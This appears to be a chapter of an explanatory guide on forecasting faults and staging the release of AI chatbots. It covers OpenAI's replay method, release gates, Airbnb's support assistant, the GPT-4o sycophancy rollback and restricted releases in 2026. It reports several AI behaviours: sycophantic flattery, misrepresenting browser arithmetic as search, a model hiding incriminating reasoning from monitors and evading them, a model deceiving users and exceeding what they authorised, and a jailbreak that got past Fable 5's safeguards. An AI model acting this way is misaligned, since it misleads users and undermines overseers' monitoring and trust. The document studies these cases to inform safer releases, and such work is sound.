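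Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay real conversations to avoid artificial ones. They cut off a stored ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method is a shadow replay that uses old requests instead of live ones. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

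OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts of fault rates. If a fault occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about seven. When a fault's rate changed by at least half between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time.

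Two results are reasons for caution about these forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each fault would remain as common as in the previous model, although they did better for most of the faults whose rates changed substantially. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search, was far too low. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. At 10 million replies a day, that would mean 3,520 cases a day instead of the predicted 170. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

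OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A million replays have a 9.5 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, the same chance that the household company had of seeing its drain-cleaner fault.

Replaying also captures only one new reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would have responded or whether the new model would have made a delusion worse over the following week. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions. But they were predicting faults that a grader could identify in a single reply, so this is weak evidence about harms that build up slowly.

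The method works best when future users resemble past ones. A company running its first preview has no past conversations, but it can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, at least for a general chatbot. WildChat may be less useful for a specialized product, because it probably contains few questions about subjects such as limescale.

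Agents are harder to replay, because a new version might send a real email or delete a real file. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of websites and other software. They tested this on 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff, for which they had the complete code. With only a basic imitation, a judge model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could draw on the original record, the code and other information, the judge chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. A developer whose agent acts on customers' accounts will rarely have such complete records.

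### Forecasting faults that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem in the launch example, that a model may behave safely throughout a small beta and then fail among billions of requests. The method relies on the fact that a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one when it is asked again. This might happen only once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the probability of a dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability.

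Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions most likely to produce a harmful answer. As engineers test more questions, the worst one they find gets worse in a fairly regular way. In an invented example, they have tested 1,000 questions and want to know what to expect from 100,000.

| Number of questions | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst question | How the engineers know |
|---|---|---|
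| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Between 100 and 1,000 questions, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast has it shrink by another third with each tenfold increase. In the notation of Jones and colleagues, the engineers convert each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

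ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of questions that score above ψ, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best. To forecast the worst of 100,000 questions, they set n to 100,000 and solve for ψ. They can then estimate the chance of at least one dangerous answer when users ask n different questions once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every question has the same probability, this is the formula for seeing a fault at least once.

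Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of all their forecasts of the worst question. Forecasts that can be off by a factor of ten are much more useful to a developer deciding whether a danger that has never appeared in the preview deserves attention before launch than to somebody planning how many reviewers to hire.

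In most of these experiments, the team used the model's output probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce one particular dangerous sentence. This takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. When the team generated full replies instead, they needed at least 100 per question. Their largest test was only about 1,000 times the size of the sample, whereas a year at 10 million sessions a day is 365,000 times the size of a 10,000-session preview.

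A forecast from a beta is reliable only if the sampled questions come from the same distribution as those asked after launch. Jones and colleagues suggest that beta data can help with this, but accept that attackers may adapt their questions to the model and that users may find new purposes for it. A forecast based on well-behaved volunteers will therefore underestimate the risk from hostile users.

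Later methods need less testing, but that condition still applies. Angell and colleagues combine their unsafe models with a similar kind of extrapolation to predict the average and worst risk on untested questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the model's inner workings. It generates prompts by a fixed random procedure, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 replies were enough to estimate how often a model produced extremely long output.

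Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use. A developer could use them to compare two versions of a product, but not to predict how many customers will encounter a fault.

Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecast while people are using the product. With each new group of users, the developer would measure the riskiest questions again and estimate how much more people could use the product before a dangerous answer became likely. Each forecast would then extrapolate over a much shorter distance and use questions from the newest users.

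## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw access

The household company can never read enough sessions to rule out every fault, so it has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to let more people use its chatbot. Admitting them gradually limits the harm from a wrong decision.

### How a staged release works

In a staged release, the developer usually begins with a shadow replay, then runs a canary, giving the new version to a small share of users. The canary is often also an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the old or new version and staff compare the two groups. Reviewers read conversations from the new version. If it meets the launch gates, the developer extends it to a larger share of users, checks again, and continues until everyone has it. Engineers keep the old version ready throughout in case they need to roll back.

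If the household company releases the chatbot with the drain-cleaner fault to everyone at once, there will be about 100 cases a day, or 700 in the first week. If it starts with 1 per cent of customers, there will be about seven that week. But those seven will be among 700,000 sessions, and reviewers who read 1 per cent of all the sessions will have only a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The small first stage therefore limits the damage much more reliably than it reveals the fault. If nobody notices the seven cases, the company will move to the next stage believing that the first one went well.

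### Fixing the gates and giving someone the power to hold

A team that has worked on a new version for months wants to release it, and a long list of measurements nearly always includes some good ones. *JourneyFormer* (2026), a paper about the models that rank search results at Airbnb, describes a rule that leaves less room for choice. Tests usually run for three weeks. A new model can launch only if it improves the main business measures with a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5 per cent of the time. The model must also violate no guardrail, a limit on other measures that must not get worse.

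That protection largely disappears if the team picks its main measure after seeing the results. If the new model makes no difference and the team tests ten independent measures, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck.

A gate should also specify how many conversations reviewers must read. Suppose it allows bad replies up to 1 per cent, and reviewers grade 1,000 replies. A version with a true rate of 1.5 per cent will still pass about 12 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the company could accept no more than four bad replies in the 1,000. But then a version with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would fail more often than it passed. Only a larger sample reduces both the chance of passing a version that exceeds the limit and the chance of failing one that meets it.

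Release gates cover only what people thought to measure, so somebody also needs the power to hold a release when the numbers look good but something still seems wrong. It makes sense to let one person hold a release but require several to widen it, because a week's delay is usually easier to make up for than an injury. The bonus of the person who can hold it should not depend on the launch date. She should also have to write down her reason and what evidence would change her mind. Otherwise a hold can go on indefinitely, and colleagues will look for ways around her.

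### Airbnb's support assistant

Airbnb also has a chatbot that handles millions of conversations a month, helping guests and hosts with problems such as cancellations and refunds. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced it. In the old system, one model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model decides what to do, such as whether to show a refund option or pass the customer to a human agent, and a smaller model writes the reply.

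Airbnb introduced the new system in two steps. At first the large model worked from information that other software had already fetched, and later it could choose what to look up. Introducing the changes separately made it easier to tell which one had caused a fault. The company also set numerical gates.

| Measure | Gate | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | At most 1% | Not published |
| Correct replies | At least 90% | 91.7% |
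| Replies supported by the retrieved information | At least 75% | 87.6% |
| Wrongly offered actions, such as a refund option (false-positive proportion) | At most 7% | 5.5% |
| Recall for actions that it should offer | At least 60% | 70.5% |
| Time within which 90% of replies arrive | At most 10 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The fixed gates affected what Airbnb released. Another set of instructions raised recall for actions to 77.4 per cent and slightly improved the overall balance of recall and precision, but its false-positive proportion was 8 per cent. Without a fixed limit, the team could easily have argued that the extra recall was worth one more percentage point of false positives.

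The new system narrowly passed the gate for correctness. Other models graded about 1,000 replies, so its true score could be between about 90 and 93 per cent. The old system scored 92.6 per cent on the same requests and also did better on tone and repetition. The gates were minimum standards, so the new system could pass them despite being worse than the old one on some measures. However, it stopped referring to actions that didn't exist, which the old system had done in 2.1 per cent of replies.

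Before giving the system to more users, Airbnb had 28 people review 1,173 conversations. They made 2,335 judgements, with two people labelling each item independently. One development version passed the checks on correctness and support but failed a gate for risk, and Airbnb did not widen its use. Zhao and colleagues don't name the risk or give the threshold, so outsiders can't judge how strict the gate was. The episode is still good evidence for having a separate risk gate, because a version can answer more than nine in ten questions correctly and make its few errors where they do the most harm, for example by promising a customer a refund they won't get.

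The team also used classifiers to compare five kinds of risk in the two systems' replies to the same requests. Problems with cancellations and refunds appeared in 7.6 per cent of the old system's replies and 8.4 per cent of the new system's. The difference could be due to chance, but with fewer than 3,000 replies from each system, a real increase of two percentage points is also possible. Zhao and colleagues therefore present the comparison as monitoring evidence, not as proof that the systems are equally safe.

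In the next stage, 5 per cent of users got the new system in an A/B test. By 5 March 2026, the test included 1,346 users on the new system and 1,328 on the old one.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that sent the user to a human agent at the user's request | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Replies that offered to connect the user to a human | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Users' actual transfers to human agents | 8.6% | 8.2% |

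About as many users reached a human agent as before (third row), which makes it less likely that the assistant abandoned people who needed one by offering human help less often (first two rows). The share of users who solved their problem without an agent rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12. In a longer and larger test, with about 139,000 sessions on each system, the increase was only about 1.8 points, so a company that had planned its staffing on the early figure would have cut too many agents.

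Some dangers were too rare to measure in any of these samples. Most kinds of safety-sensitive request, which the assistant must pass to a human, each made up well under 0.1 per cent of messages. The team checked roughly 2,300 replies for risk, so it could expect at most two or three requests of any such kind, too few to estimate how often the assistant fails to pass them on. Airbnb instead monitors these failures in live use. It also runs separate classifiers that send such requests to a human regardless of the main model's output, and staff follow up flagged conversations. By the rule of three, even a harm that none of the 1,346 users suffered could affect as many as one user in 450.

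The test also left out most languages. The platform supports 11, but during the experiment the assistant received messages almost entirely in English, Spanish and French. In the week when Airbnb compared languages, the new system received only 179 French messages. Speakers of German, Japanese and five other languages still got an older chatbot. Airbnb expands access by region and language, which is sensible only if it tests the assistant again in each new language.

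### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. The update had passed OpenAI's tests and had pleased the users who tried it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In this case, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make a model favour some kinds of reply over others. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal,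 which had limited sycophancy.

The review before release included automated tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts on the staff also talked to the model, and a small A/B test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product.

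OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had specifically asked the experts to look for it, and none of the tests used for launch decisions measured it. OpenAI went with the users over the experts. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers trusting the numbers over the experts the biggest mistake.

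The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

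About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had held the release at 5 per cent of users over that weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have been exposed to the fault. But a slower release would not necessarily have led to a better decision, because the A/B test was already a small stage and its results had favoured launching. Staff also needed to measure something other than user approval.

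### Why approval pointed the wrong way

A user who taps the thumbs-up button is rating how a reply feels at that moment. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job for an untested business may enjoy an enthusiastic answer but regret it six months later, long after the rating was recorded. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings were also no longer an independent check, because OpenAI had used them to train the model and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the model will also score well on a test that measures approval.

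Averages hide the problem even when some users object. Suppose 80 per cent of ratings for the old version are positive. The new version is more agreeable, so it gets 83 per cent on ordinary questions, but it gives reckless encouragement in the 2 per cent of conversations that involve a serious decision. Even if every user in those conversations recognises the encouragement as reckless and presses thumbs-down, the overall figure rises to 81.3 per cent. To notice the fault, staff would have to look at those conversations separately.

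### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, "in some cases", an opt-in alpha phase in which users would try a version before its release and give feedback directly.

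There is decent evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment review that can block even internal use. The review assesses how well the model keeps to what its developer and users intend. OpenAI also shelved a later model partly because it misreported its own work. Both cases involve OpenAI's most capable models, so they don't establish that one tester's unease could now stop a routine change to ChatGPT's tone, the kind of decision OpenAI faced in April 2025.

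Evidence for the opt-in phase is weaker. OpenAI used "alpha testers" for Astra in 2026, but they were a small group with access to its advanced cybersecurity functions, whereas the 2025 promise was about ordinary users who volunteer to comment on how a model behaves. OpenAI promised this only for some cases, so outsiders can't easily say that it broke its word either.

### Restricted and withdrawn releases in 2026

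Developers limited access to several models in 2026 mainly to contain a danger, not to learn from testers, although announcements of the two kinds of preview can sound alike. A developer that wants to learn needs testers who resemble its future users, and it can admit more people once it has seen enough. If it is containing a danger, it chooses people it trusts and waits until its safeguards are strong enough for everyone else. A bank's security team that uses a model to repair the bank's own software reveals little about what a criminal would try, so months of trouble-free use by such customers are weak evidence that a general release would be safe.

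| Model | Who had access | Reason for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Danger of cyberattacks |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public from 9 June, nobody from 12 June, the public again from 1 July | A US government order |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from 3 September, with paying users to follow within days | Danger of cyberattacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public access in October as planned | Poor results in internal safety tests |

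Claw Times, a news aggregator, reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The White House reportedly opposed wider access, partly because of the security risk and because more demand might strain the government's own use of the model. The second reason is unrelated to safety, so an outsider can't infer from a restriction alone how dangerous a developer or government thinks a model is.

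OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around those safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other monitoring have to deal with the requests it doesn't refuse.

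The first customers were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", but the most advanced cyber functions remained limited to the small group of testers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* mentions users' frustration at the staggered release and an apology from Sam Altman. A few days is long enough to catch an obvious failure, but too short to learn much about failures that are rare or slow to appear.

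Astra also makes some of the evidence for widening access harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's other tests support its view that Astra behaves better, but some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

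Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It limited Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

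The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A script that Willison (2026) was running every minute lost access at 9.59 p.m., with an error message directing him to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could act within five hours partly because it only had to switch a model off, whereas OpenAI had to move all of GPT-4o's users to another version without interrupting the service.

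Anthropic disputed the order. It said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that even its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so the main source for the technical case against the order is Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. There is also a reasonable argument for a temporary stop. When a bypass first becomes known, nobody can be sure how much more it allows, and a few days offline do less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. That argument weakens as testing continues, and the suspension lasted 19 days.

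The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) notes that the model did not change. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests from ordinary programmers. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of vetted US organisations.

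The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what kind of bypass should lead to a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic tied the most severe class to an immediate response. A scale like this would set a threshold for withdrawing access, provided the government also accepts it.

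OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

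A model that misreports its actions is especially hard to preview, because users and reviewers rely partly on its account of what it did to notice mistakes. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company would have liked to show a new model, so it is fairly convincing evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But OpenAI has not published the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

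### Whether a release makes users test subjects

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that its tests can't predict every problem, and that real use helps it notice subtle ones and learn what matters to people. This lesson also supports releasing products early, and there is good evidence for it. Bing's testers had far longer conversations than Microsoft's internal tests would typically produce, and Therabot's participants asked for medical advice that its developers had not planned for.

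The objection is that people who come to a chatbot for help become subjects in a test they didn't choose. The patients who tried AMIE knew that they were in a study and that a physician was watching. OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so people who asked for advice that weekend had no obvious way to know that the model was new. A test may also affect people who don't use the product, such as the window cleaner whose appointment the household agent cancelled.

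Somebody has to be the first to use an update, however long the developer tests it. That justifies a small first group, but it is a weak reason to give an update to 500 million people within two days. This reasoning also applies only to faults that staff could not reasonably have found themselves. OpenAI's staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk and could have tested for it before the release, instead of leaving users to discover the fault.

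Asking for volunteers answers much of the objection about consent. But people who sign up for an alpha phase are probably more interested in AI and quicker to notice a strange reply, so the developer will learn less about lonely users who believe whatever the model says. A sensible order is to start with informed volunteers, then add randomly chosen ordinary users, who get a notice that the version is new and a button to return to the old one. The notice may make people more careful than usual, but that is a smaller problem than testing the new version on them without their knowledge.

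Holding back a new version also harms users if that version is safer than the old one. While Airbnb ran its A/B test, users in the control group kept an assistant that sometimes referred to actions that didn't exist, so both groups faced some risk. This is a good reason to end a test as soon as the evidence is clear, but not to skip it, since nobody knew beforehand which group would do better.

### A decision for the household chatbot

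The household company wants to expand access from 2,000 customers to 20,000. Its original requirement, no dangerous advice in 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, was weak because a version as bad as the first would pass 37 per cent of the time. Before collecting any new data, the company raises the number of sessions to 3,000, which cuts that chance to 5 per cent. Reading them takes 150 hours. A much better version, which gives dangerous advice in one session in 10,000, would still fail about a quarter of the time, and the company accepts this.

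It has also built a classifier for dangerous mixtures and planted 100 invented sessions to test it. Before running the tests, it writes down which results on each measure would lead to which decision.

| Measure | Widen to 20,000 | Hold at 2,000 | Withdraw or roll back | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice in 3,000 random sessions | None | 1 or 2 | 3 or more | None | Widen |
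| Dangerous advice on 300 new questions about mixtures | 3 or fewer | 4 to 15 | 16 or more | 2 | Widen |
| Needless refusals on 500 harmless questions | 25 or fewer | 26 to 75 | 76 or more | 19 | Widen |
| Planted sessions that the classifier flags, out of 100 | 90 or more | 60 to 89 | 59 or fewer | 83 | Hold |
| Longest wait before a person reads a serious flag | Up to 1 hour | Up to 4 hours | Over 4 hours | 50 minutes | Widen |
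| Reviewers' written objections | All settled | Any unsettled | Any that describes an urgent danger | 1 unsettled | Hold |

The worst result decides, so the company holds. A confirmed injury would take the chatbot offline at once, whatever the other rows contained.

The marketing director objects that four of the six results are good and that 93 per cent of customers' ratings are positive. The company deliberately left ratings out of the table because they can miss problems like the one in a reviewer's unresolved objection. The reviewer has noticed that the chatbot gives way when customers insist that they know better, and customers who get their way rarely complain.

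The classifier's result matters more with 20,000 customers than with the present 2,000. Finding no dangerous advice in 3,000 sessions does not rule out a rate of one case in 1,000. If each customer has one session a week, that rate would mean 20 dangerous answers a week among 20,000 customers, and a classifier with 83 per cent recall would miss three or four of them. With 2,000 customers, it would miss about one every three weeks.

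The head of review, who can hold the release on her own, sets two conditions for ending the hold. The classifier must flag at least 90 of 100 newly written sessions, because engineers will have used the old ones to improve it. The chatbot must also keep to its safety advice in at least 195 of 200 test conversations in which the customer argues back. She chooses both thresholds before the engineers start work and schedules the next decision for four weeks later. If the new version meets both conditions and still passes the other tests, the company will admit the 18,000 new customers over three weeks, starting with 1,000, and keep the current version running in case it has to move them back.
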